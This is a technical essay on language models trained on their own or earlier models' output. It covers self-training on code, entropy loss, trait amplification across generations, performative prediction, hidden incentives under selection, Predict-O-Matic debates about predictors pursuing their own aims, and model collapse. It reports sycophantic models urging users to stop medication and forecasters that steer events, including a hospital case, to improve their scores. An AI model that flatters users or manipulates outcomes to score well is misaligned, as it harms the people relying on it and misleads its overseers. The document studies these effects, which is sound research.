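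On average, the model would have learned nothing from exact samples of its own distribution, so the gain must have come from the sampling settings. This run used a temperature of 1.6, which flattens the probabilities, so a low temperature was not the cause. Truncation then kept the 20 most likely tokens and, from those, the smallest set with at least 80% of the probability.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", the code so far allows only one sensible token, although the model still gives a little probability to many wrong ones. At a "fork", several continuations would work, such as a loop or a recursive function. The table shows what their settings do to an invented example of each.

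| Position and token | Original model | At temperature 1.6 | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: the correct token | 96% | 81.3% | 100% |
| Lock: four wrong tokens together | 4% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Fork: first option | 50% | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| Fork: second option | 30% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Fork: third option | 15% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Fork: fourth option | 5% | 9.7% | 0% |

The same settings make the lock certain and the fork more even. Temperature alone can't do both, because lowering it makes the fork less even and raising it makes errors more likely at the lock. Sampling the original model with these settings would also give the probabilities in the last column, so the table explains only part of the gain. After training, however, one can apply temperature and truncation again, to a distribution that has already lost many of its errors. Tuning the original model's temperature was a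 poor substitute for training, since its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Further tests support the idea that the shape of the probabilities matters more than the quality of the programs. Without truncation during training, scores depended mostly on the product of the training and test temperatures, as the multiplication rule predicts, and peaked when that product was about 1.2. The team also did a deliberately bad run, sampling at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish, yet the model trained on them scored 48.1%. The theory doesn't fully account for that result. If the model had fit the samples exactly, training would only have raised its temperature, which anyone can do without training, so imperfect fitting probably contributed.

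The method needs no correct answers, but it still relies on outside information, because people chose the programming problems and the sampling settings. The team explored those settings on LiveCodeBench itself, which may have inflated the gain a little, though the same model also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older and larger version of the test. The share of problems solved in at least one of five tries rose from 53.5% to 71.6% on v6, a larger gain than in the single-try score, which suggests that the model still tried varied approaches.

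Much of the improvement seems to depend on the assumption behind truncation that unlikely tokens are usually mistakes. This is often true of code, but in the museum sentence "dusk" is rare and correct, so truncation would remove a fact about how people write. On tests outside competitive programming, the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models kept roughly the same scores, but a 4-billion-parameter one fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting.

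### Repeated passes over the same samples

The cancellation also requires samples from the current model. Training on a sample changes the model slightly, so on a second pass the sample comes from an earlier version of the model.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on each of 100 questions. It samples one answer to each and trains on those answers until it has memorized them. It will now answer "yes" with certainty to about 70 of the questions and "no" with certainty to about 30. Its overall share of "yes" answers is still about 70%, but it has become overconfident, with its entropy on each question dropping from 0.88 bits to zero.

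*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured this effect in a small Qwen model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its answers. The standard version used top-p sampling at 0.95 and two passes over the answers. The entropy of the model's answers fell 60%, from 0.42 bits per token in the first round to 0.17 in the fifth. The researchers then removed the two distortions, separately and together.

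| Sampling | Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | Two passes | 79.5% |
| Exact | Two passes | 85.6% |
| Top-p 0.95 | Two passes over half the answers | 88.1% |
| Top-p 0.95 | One pass | 94.4% |
| Exact | One pass | about 100% |

Repetition caused most of the loss of entropy, and truncation caused the rest. The run with half the answers had as many training steps as the one-pass run, so fewer training steps don't fully explain the benefit of a single pass. With neither distortion, entropy stayed between 0.42 and 0.43 bits in a single run, closely matching the constant entropy that the identity predicts.

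Truncation also reinforced itself. Top-p sampling at 0.95 always picks the most likely token when that token has a probability of at least 95%, which was the case for 73% of the tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

The model's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence rose. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%. Sumit and colleagues could undo most of the change in confidence by adjusting the temperature, without using the correct answers. They also found that steady entropy on the trivia answers didn't guarantee steady confidence on other tasks, since the model from the undistorted run became underconfident on the multiple-choice test.

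### Older samples and imperfect fits

On the web, most synthetic text comes from models that developers have since replaced. If the current coin has p = 0.7 and the samples come from an older one with p = 0.6, the average push is 0.6/0.7 − 0.4/0.3 = −0.48 times the learning rate, which moves the model back towards 0.6. Training on old samples therefore makes a model more like the older one, whose output may have been more or less varied. A model trained from scratch can learn a lot from an older model's text, and the average push reaches zero only when the two match.

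Developers often cap unusually large gradients to keep training stable, which can itself introduce a bias. In the coin example, the rare outcome, tails, produces the larger gradient. A cap of 2 would reduce the gradient from tails from 3.33 to 2 but leave the gradient from heads at 1.43. The average would then be 0.7 × 1.43 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 towards heads. In practice, developers usually cap the average gradient over a batch of many samples, where common and rare tokens mix, so the bias should be much smaller.

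Training can also stop short of fully fitting the samples. Suppose each round starts with a fresh coin at p = 0.5, and training moves p only 80% of the way to the share of heads in the samples. If the first samples are 70% heads, the next models have p = 0.66, 0.63 and 0.60. Whatever made the first samples unusual fades because each round reproduces only part of it.

### Do traits grow from one model to the next?

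A loop might also amplify traits other than predictability. If a model flatters its users, its text might teach the next model to flatter them more. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, for which they used examples of risky financial advice.

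In one experiment, a seed model was fine-tuned on a small set of examples that showed one trait. Text sampled from it was used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, whose samples were then used to fine-tune the next fresh copy, and so on. Since every cycle started from the same original model, a trait could carry over only through the sampled text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

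In the first set of experiments, the models trained on chats in which users asked for advice. Most traits faded or stayed level. Faith in luck grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 sampled chats per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made traits last without making them stronger. With 250 or 1,000 chats per cycle, bliss held roughly steady, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

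Documents are closer to what a developer collects from the web. Roe and colleagues tested three of the traits on four models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote free-form text that continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the examples they highlight from the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

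These results are roughly what we would expect from the identity and its exceptions. Incomplete copying makes traits fade, small samples occasionally produce lucky runs, and larger samples reduce the noise. However, the experiments are limited by their scale. They use at most about a thousand samples per cycle, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and 12 questions give only a rough measure of a trait.

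Amplification was also hard to reproduce. The team repeated several of the chat runs that had shown it, keeping the seed model but changing the random choices in later cycles. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats, with 36 of 60 for hopelessness and 7 of 110 for the other traits. When the team also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 repeats showed amplification. This probably understates how common amplification is, because some retrained seed models barely had the trait. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could take a model from the 5% threshold on the trait score to the 40% threshold. In documents, amplification persisted under some changes to the training settings, but most changes led to decay.

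When a trait did grow, the text usually got worse. The luckiest model wrote little except lucky emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies or the user's own words. Misaligned documents became short and repetitive. Many of these cases would be easy to spot, and a developer would be unlikely to release such a model. Sycophancy was a worrying exception. The sycophantic models fell back on stock phrases of praise but remained fluent, even while encouraging users to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

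Direct preference optimization (DPO) gave a different result. It trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training from the latest model instead of starting over. Bliss and faith in luck now grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The responses mostly remained coherent and at first became more varied, though their sentences became much shorter.

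The average step isn't zero here, because each pair pushes the model away from the original and towards its latest version, as a user who always preferred the newest style would. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. But continuing from the latest model wasn't enough to cause amplification. The researchers found no significant amplification when they trained a single model continually on its own documents with ordinary log loss.

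## Whether log loss rewards predictable text

A model that always writes "nine" has a log loss of zero on its own text, but training a model on its own samples does not, on average, move it towards zero loss. Splitting the gradient of performative risk into two terms shows why.

### Two terms in the gradient

Performative risk is a model's average loss over text drawn from D(θ). If D_θ(x) is the probability of text x in that distribution, a change in the parameters alters both the loss on x and how common x is. The gradient therefore has two parts:

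∇PR(θ) = Σ D_θ(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ) + Σ ℓ(x; θ) ∇D_θ(x).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first sum, with the text held fixed, "learning" and the second, which comes from the change in the text, "steering."

Ordinary retraining follows only the learning term, because the corpus stays fixed while training adjusts the parameters. To compute the steering term, a developer would have to know how the corpus would have differed if a different model had been deployed.

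Researchers have found ways to estimate this for simpler models. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) assumes an explicit rule for how deployment moves the data, then computes both terms and follows their sum. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) assumes a particular form for the data distribution and estimates how it shifts with the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) fits a model of the distribution map, then searches for the lowest performative risk under it. Steering enters each method because researchers deliberately included it.

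When a corpus contains only the model's own samples, the performative risk is the model's entropy. The learning term averages to zero, so the gradient consists only of the steering term. For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, one step would raise that chance by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, times the learning rate. Further steps would keep raising it until heads was certain.

Ordinary log-loss training makes every sampled token more likely, with the largest adjustments for rare ones. The steering step instead makes each sampled token less likely, in proportion to its loss. It therefore treats a rare token as a mistake in the model's writing rather than in its predictions, as ordinary training does.

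Retraining without steering can converge reliably to a model with a very poor score. In one family of examples from Miller and colleagues, retraining converges whenever the factor ρ is below 1, but when ρ is between 1/2 and 1, it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### A corpus that is half human

Suppose people choose a certain word 70% of the time in some context, and half the corpus is synthetic (λ = 0.5). If the deployed model gives the word probability p, its share in that context in the next corpus is 0.35 + 0.5p. The table gives losses in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The last two columns show how far each term would move p per unit of learning rate.

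| Model's p | Share in next corpus | Entropy of the text | Loss from misfit | Performative risk | Push from learning | Push from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.6730 | 0.0201 | 0.6931 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.70 (stable) | 0.70 | 0.6109 | 0 | 0.6109 | 0 | +0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.5623 | 0.0074 | 0.5697 | −0.31 | +0.69 |
| 0.90 (near the optimum) | 0.80 | 0.5004 | 0.0444 | 0.5448 | −1.11 | +1.10 |

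Retraining settles at the human figure of 0.70, where the loss is 0.611. A model that starts at 0.90 moves to 0.80, then 0.75, then 0.725, and so on toward 0.70. The lowest performative risk, about 0.545, is close to 0.90, where the two pushes nearly cancel. The optimal model overstates the word's frequency even in its own corpus, where the word appears only about 80% of the time.

A small amount of steering barely reduces accuracy. Moving p from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the entropy of the text by 0.0043 and adds a misfit of only 0.00006, so a check of the model's calibration on the new corpus would hardly detect it. Old human writing is a better test. On human text, the model at 0.90 has a loss of 0.765, a quarter higher than the faithful model's 0.611.

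The optimal probability for the popular word rises with the synthetic share, from 0.72 at λ = 0.1 to above 0.99 at λ = 0.9. With that much synthetic text, it hardly matters which word the model favours. A model that used the popular word 2% of the time would have a performative risk of 0.36, still far below the faithful model's 0.611.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analysed the same arithmetic for forecasters. In Chan's "drift" model, the true probability of an event moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast, just as the word's share of the corpus moves a fraction λ of the way towards p. Chan considered strictly proper scoring rules, such as log loss and squared loss, under which a forecaster with no influence on the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Under drift, the honest forecast is not optimal for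 any of these rules unless the probability is exactly 50%. Forecasters do better by overstating probabilities above 50% and understating those below.

The amount of exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. With squared loss, the risk in the 0.7 example is 0.35 − 0.2p, so the best forecast is 100%. Log loss prevents this as long as people sometimes use other words, because the loss is infinite when a word appears that the model had given zero probability.

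In Chan's other model, a confident forecast instead pulls the true probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. The best forecast is then less extreme than the true probability. Crawled model output resembles drift, since a word the model writes more often becomes more common in the corpus.

### Forecasters who aim for the best score

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the general case of an expert, human or AI, who knows how a forecast will affect events and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. It counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the expert's beliefs about what will happen once the forecast is public. For probability forecasts, this is the same as performative stability.

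They proved that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. At a fixed point, the learning term is zero, so the score can be at its best only if the steering term is also zero. In the drift model, this requires a probability of exactly 50%. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the chance that the steering term is zero at a fixed point is zero (leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely).

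The largest possible error in the best-scoring forecast depends on how much the expert influences the outcome. Suppose the score is squared loss, there are two outcomes, and each percentage point added to the forecast moves the true probability by α points. The forecast can then differ from the resulting probability by at most α/2, or 10 percentage points at α = 0.2. In simulations, the largest error reached this bound for every α up to 0.5. With stronger influence, the largest error shrank because events came to match almost any forecast.

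Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Half the errors were between 0.04 and 0.14. These are toy responses, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of any effect on the web, but they show that the errors also occur outside contrived cases.

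Replacing log loss with another proper scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem. With two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by making accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The worst-case error then grows at least in proportion to the expert's influence when that influence is small.

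Repeated risk minimization does help, since it leads to honest forecasts when it converges, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers' responses make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all fixed points. A first forecast of 50% produces a true chance of 47.6%, and repeated updating lowers the forecast to 10%. A first forecast of 70% produces a true chance of 71.8%, and repeated updating raises the forecast to 90%.

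An expert choosing among these fixed points to minimize log loss would avoid 60%, which has the highest entropy, and would be indifferent between 10% and 90%. Retraining involves no such choice, so the starting point alone determines whether the bank is likely to fail. In either case, the forecast matches the actual probability of failure.

### Why pretraining ignores consequences

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a blog post from 2023, describes the pretraining of language models on human text as consequence-blind. The text already exists, so the training objective does not reward predictions for their effects. According to the post, a model trained this way can still look ahead. Predicting the next move in a chess game may require working out the moves after it, and training can also lead a network to use some of its computation on one token to prepare for later ones.

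A reader's comment on the post illustrates the difference with two-symbol texts in which a 0 is always followed by another 0, while the symbol after a 1 is hard to predict. A model could make its second prediction easier by starting with 0 more often. Training does not reward this, because it scores the second prediction given the actual first symbol, whatever the model predicted.

According to the post, this argument partly fails when models train on text that other models wrote or influenced, and the results are unclear. The text then depends on what models do. But each corpus stays fixed during training, which keeps the steering term out of the gradient. Programmers sometimes get the same effect with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing gradients. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that retraining methods of this kind reach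 fixed points, though it warns that such a predictor might still influence outcomes while finding one.

### Does only the successor benefit?

Log loss does not seem to reward a model for writing predictable text, because developers have usually finished training the model by the time its output reaches a corpus. Predictable output can then lower only the loss of the model's successor.

The 0.7 example gives a way to test this argument. The table shows a new model's loss on a corpus split equally between human text and the previous model's output.

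| | Previous model uses the word 70% of the time | Previous model uses it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| New model predicts 70% | 0.611 | 0.526 |
| New model predicts 90% | 0.765 | 0.545 |

A new model does better at 70% than at 90%, whatever the previous model did, but two successive models do better if both are at 90% than if both are at 70%. Successive generations are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

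The argument is right about training steps. A new model's training treats the previous model's text as fixed, so nothing in it favours 90% for the sake of later generations. It makes little difference whether the developer starts afresh or continues training the deployed model. If the developer continues training, the model that wrote the text does get the lower loss, but the gradient still doesn't include the effect of its earlier parameters on the corpus.

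The argument fails when someone judges a whole series of models by its results. Suppose one training recipe always produces models at 70% and another always produces them at 90%, perhaps because of a difference in sampling or later training. If each recipe has its own series of corpora, the second has the lower loss in every generation after the first (0.545 against 0.611). A developer who kept the recipe with the lower loss would select for predictable text without computing a steering term.

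If the developer instead compares both models on the same crawl, the faithful one has the lower loss: 0.611 against 0.765 when the previous model used the word 70% of the time, and 0.526 against 0.545 when it used the word 90% of the time. Loss on newly crawled text is therefore safe for choosing between two candidates on one corpus, but misleading as a measure of progress from one year's crawl to the next. The year-to-year comparison yields only one result per generation, so any selection it causes would probably be slow. That selection would be even weaker on a web that mixes text from rival models.

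### Selection in small experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection can introduce steering. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a learner's score. They call it hidden if the learner would not acquire that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. By these definitions, log loss on new crawls gives a model an incentive to write predictable text, which stays hidden under ordinary retraining.

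The first test was a prediction task scored by squared error. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the loss in the next.

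The second test was a prisoner's dilemma between a learner and its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −1/2. The experimenters set the learner to count only the current reward, so it passes the test if it learns to defect.

Ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, predicting above 0.5 in the first test and cooperating in the second, although the measure of performance had not changed.

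Shorter intervals led to more failures, and learners failed even when selection took place after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation explains this. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. Population-based training then copies its parameters, and the copies go on cooperating.

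To check this explanation, they separated the correlation from the longer view. When they replaced population-based training with an outer training loop that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning without selection or any weight on future rewards. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In three of the five runs shown, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last action, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the estimated value of cooperating stayed close to that of defecting.

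When selection happened after every step, each score covered only the current round, so it left out the later benefit of the current action. Cooperation still spread, because the learners that cooperated were mostly those already benefiting from earlier cooperation. Training recipes could spread in the same way if developers compared them across separate corpora, because a recipe that produces predictable text now probably also produced the text in its current corpus.

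Rotating learners through separate copies of the environment removed most of the effect, because each learner's investment then benefited the next one to arrive. The unwanted behaviour, cooperation, fell close to its level without selection, but it still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step.

Rotation didn't work in a more elaborate simulation of a news site, where showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the accuracy of the site's click predictions faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. When models of equal accuracy were compared, it caused extra change only above about 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker models couldn't exploit their influence on users. The simulation had these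 effects on users built in, so it is evidence about how selection acts on such effects, not about how large they are on real sites.

In November 2023, *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models, but reported no results. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so it isn't obvious how to give a finished model its goal. Explaining the goal in a prompt would make a failure hard to interpret, since the model might just be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. The post's preferred method is to fine-tune the model on the game with rewards for the current round only. If the model still cooperated, that would be stronger evidence of a problem, though a capable model might recognize a test described in its training data.

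### Rewards after deployment

Training encourages steering more directly when developers reward a system for the accuracy of its published predictions. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, whether the system foresaw the outcome or influenced it. If the reward is the negative log loss on events that the prediction affected, training follows both terms of the gradient.

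*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example in which this would be disastrous. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Retraining never settles, because patients get the extra care after a forecast of 90%, which lowers their chance of dying to 20%, but don't get it after a forecast of 20%, so their chance is 90% again. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. At that forecast, patients don't get the extra care, 90% of them die, and the log loss is 0.44 nats. If the forecast were just over 70%, they would get the care and only 20% would die, but the log loss would be 1.03 nats.

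Hudson proposes scoring each predictor by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor that makes events easier to predict then helps its competitors as much as itself. Hudson proves that this scoring removes the incentive to manipulate a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each available option. In a toy environment, training with such a score also removed manipulative behaviour the models had already learned. Comparing two language models on the same crawl has a similar advantage, since text that is easier for both has little effect on the difference between them.

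Hudson also lists ways steering can arise even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its predictions. One is selection between models. Another is generalization, where a model learns from historical data and then behaves differently in a setting it can influence. A model might also search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.

### Predictors with goals of their own

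*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* considers whether a predictor might itself aim at low loss. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published the story in October 2019 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. In the story, a company has built a machine that predicts almost anything, and its staff argue about what the machine will do as people act on its answers.

An intern worries that several predictions could each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only makes the machine's outputs more like past observations, whereas reinforcement learning would search for outputs that bring a high reward. A machine trained only to match past observations is not guaranteed to find a self-fulfilling prediction, and it might cycle through predictions without settling on one. An economist compares the machine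 to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing events that only they foresaw. Demski didn't endorse any one character's forecast. The ending hints that part of the machine may have developed its own aims.

Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor would by default treat itself like any other object in the world. Its model of the world might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, without equating that machine with the calculation the predictor was performing. Nothing would then lead it to search for predictions that come true because it makes them.

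Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a predictor needing a model of its own behaviour could save space by reusing the machinery that already makes its predictions. It would then represent itself as itself. John_Maxwell replied that a model could easily predict its own outputs without any special awareness of being their source.

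Lukas Finnveden, also in the comments, argued that the answer depends on the training data. If a model's predictions affect the data that later determine its loss, training should eventually favour models that find self-fulfilling predictions. If the model can't influence the data and its parameters stay fixed afterwards, it probably won't behave this way. Pretraining on a crawl falls between these cases, because earlier models influenced the data but the model in training can't. The gradient doesn't favour finding self-fulfilling predictions, so a goal of low future loss would have to come from elsewhere, such as later training or an accident of generalization.

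Even a model with such a wish would face the prisoner's dilemma between generations. If it took its predecessor's text as given and wanted a low loss only for itself, it would still do best by fitting that text. It would favour predictable writing if it also valued its successors' scores. It might also do so if it reasoned that its predecessor had probably made the same choice, because the relevant comparison would then be between 0.611 and 0.545. That reasoning relies on a correlation similar to the one that population-based training exploited, but the model would have to work it out for itself.

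Demski's own example needs neither selection nor a predictor with goals. Someone often asks the machine what they will do, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. In Demski's view, the person and the machine together carry out an optimization that neither is attempting alone. If the machine learned to anticipate this process, it could skip some of the steps and predict the more regular behaviour straight away.

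## How rare text disappears over generations

Models can drift towards predictable text even when no training step, selection process or goal favours it. Exact retraining on an unlimited amount of its own output would leave a model unchanged, but real corpora are finite and usually miss some of the rare things the model could have written. A successor trained only on such a corpus can't learn them.

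*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse and divides it into two stages. The models lose rare text in early collapse, and by late collapse their output looks little like the original text and often has much less variety. The process is easiest to analyse when each generation trains only on the previous one's output (λ = 1). *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this setting as a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

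### Refitting by counting

Suppose a model is just a table of probabilities for the word that follows "The museum opens at". To train it, a developer collects n examples of that next word and sets each word's probability to its share of the examples. These probabilities minimize log loss on the examples.

With n = 8, a model with the human probabilities should produce "dusk" once on average, but the chance that it never does is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. If that happens, the next model gives "dusk" a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. Larger samples protect common words better than rare ones. A word with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

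The word's expected probability stays at exactly 0.001 despite this loss. In the next model, its probability is zero in 37% of cases, 0.001 in another 37%, and 0.002 or more in the remaining 26%, so the gains balance the losses on average. Later generations can reverse a gain, but a loss to zero is permanent.

One measure of diversity is the chance that two words drawn from the model differ, which is 66% for the museum sentence. Drawing two words from the refitted model amounts to picking twice from the n examples. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same example and so give the same word. Otherwise they are two independent samples from the old model. Therefore

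expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × old diversity.

With eight samples per generation, expected diversity falls from 66% to 57% after one generation and to 17% after ten. With 1,000 samples, it falls by 0.1% of its current value each generation and takes 693 generations to halve.

Eventually a single word remains. Seddik and colleagues prove that the average time this takes is at least of order n and at most of order n². For the museum sentence with 1,000 samples, their formulas put the average between 875 and about 656,000 generations. Their simulations suggest that the time grows roughly in proportion to n, so the true average should be much closer to the lower limit.

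The surviving word need not be the one that was initially most common. The expected probability of "dusk" stays at 12.5%, and its actual probability ends at either zero or one, so "dusk" must survive in 12.5% of runs. Geneticists use the same mathematics for gene variants that spread or die out by luck, and *Neutral evolution* (2011) applies it to changes in human languages. In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proved for almost any kind of data that averages across runs stay constant while each run ends with a single repeated item.

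### How long a word lasts

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly words disappear. A rare word that appears c times in the original corpus survives k generations with probability close to 1 − exp(−c × g), where g depends only on k and lies between 1/k and 3/k. The table gives some values.

| Appearances in the original corpus | Chance of surviving 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
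|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

A word that appears 100 times has an even chance of lasting almost 300 generations. Suresh and colleagues also tested their formula on models that predict each word from the few before it. They trained these models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and generated a million tokens per generation. The formula's limits held for these models too, although the proof covers only single words. The researchers conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large.

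However, the relevant sample size is the number of examples in a given context. A corpus of trillions of tokens might contain thousands of sentences about the opening hours of a famous museum but only two about a village museum. Seddik and colleagues also note that dividing a corpus among many contexts leaves few samples for each, so some contexts can collapse quickly.

Unlike a table of counts, a neural network applies what it learns in one context to similar ones, and it never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. A word missing from the training data can therefore return, but its probability then depends on how the network generalizes beyond that data, and the resulting estimate may be biased.

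### Why entropy falls without a push

Jensen's inequality explains why chance reduces variety on average. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, which means that averaging several distributions gives a result with at least as much entropy as they have on average. The possible refitted models average out to the old model, so

average entropy of the refitted models ≤ entropy of their average = entropy of the old model.

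For example, a model of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model is refit to two flips sampled from it, half the time they show one heads and one tails, which leaves the model unchanged. The other half of the time, both flips match and the new model's entropy is zero. The average entropy drops to 0.5 bits, although the average probability of heads is still 50%.

Larger samples reduce the loss. With w possible words and a large sample size n, the loss is about (w − 1)/(2n) nats per generation. For the museum sentence and 1,000 samples, this is about 0.002 bits out of 1.75.

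A model's entropy is its average log loss on its own text, so as entropy falls, the series tends to become better at predicting itself. Chance can cause this even though the average training step is zero. It moves the probabilities in every direction, but because entropy is concave, moves towards uniformity raise it less than the opposite moves lower it. Steering could also make the series better at predicting itself, but if it started from the human probabilities it would favour "nine", whereas chance sometimes favours "dusk". The loss on human text gets worse, and for a table of counts it becomes infinite as soon as one human word has disappeared.

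### The Gaussian case

The same thing happens with numerical data. Suppose each generation is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) fitted to n samples from the previous one. The standard formula for estimating the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is correct on average, so the expected variance is the same in every generation. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that the actual variance goes to zero with probability one.

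Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A simpler factor, equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, also averages 1, but one rise and one fall together multiply the variance by 0.75. After 50 rises and 50 falls, less than a millionth of the variance remains. The average across all runs stays constant only because the variance becomes enormous in a few very rare runs. This is another case of Jensen's inequality, since the factor's logarithm is negative on average although the logarithm of its average is zero.

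With 100 samples, the typical variance falls by about 1% per generation. Suresh and colleagues proved that the chance of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) still exceeding a fraction f of its original value after k generations is at most

(1/f) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)).

For n = 100, this guarantees a 99% probability that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its original value after about 2,760 generations.

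Meanwhile, the estimated mean drifts and, in nearly all runs, eventually settles at a value that differs from run to run. Its expected squared distance from the original mean grows without limit, by 1/n of the original variance every generation. Here too, the growth comes from rare runs with a huge variance.

### Errors that repeat

Chance errors shrink as samples grow, but other errors may not. Shumailov and colleagues describe two. First, a model may be too limited to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. On its own, this error does damage only in the first generation, because later models fit a single curve to data generated from a single curve. Second, the training method or choice of loss can favour some solutions over others. Truncated or low-temperature sampling adds a further bias.

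Such a bias can easily outweigh chance. If the coin that lands heads 70% of the time is refitted exactly to 10,000 flips per generation, chance typically moves the probability of heads by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction over ten generations. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes heads practically certain over the same ten generations, and a larger sample doesn't prevent this.

A learner's own expectations can have a similar effect. Language evolution researchers study this through iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. As Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recount in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible hypotheses before hearing any examples.

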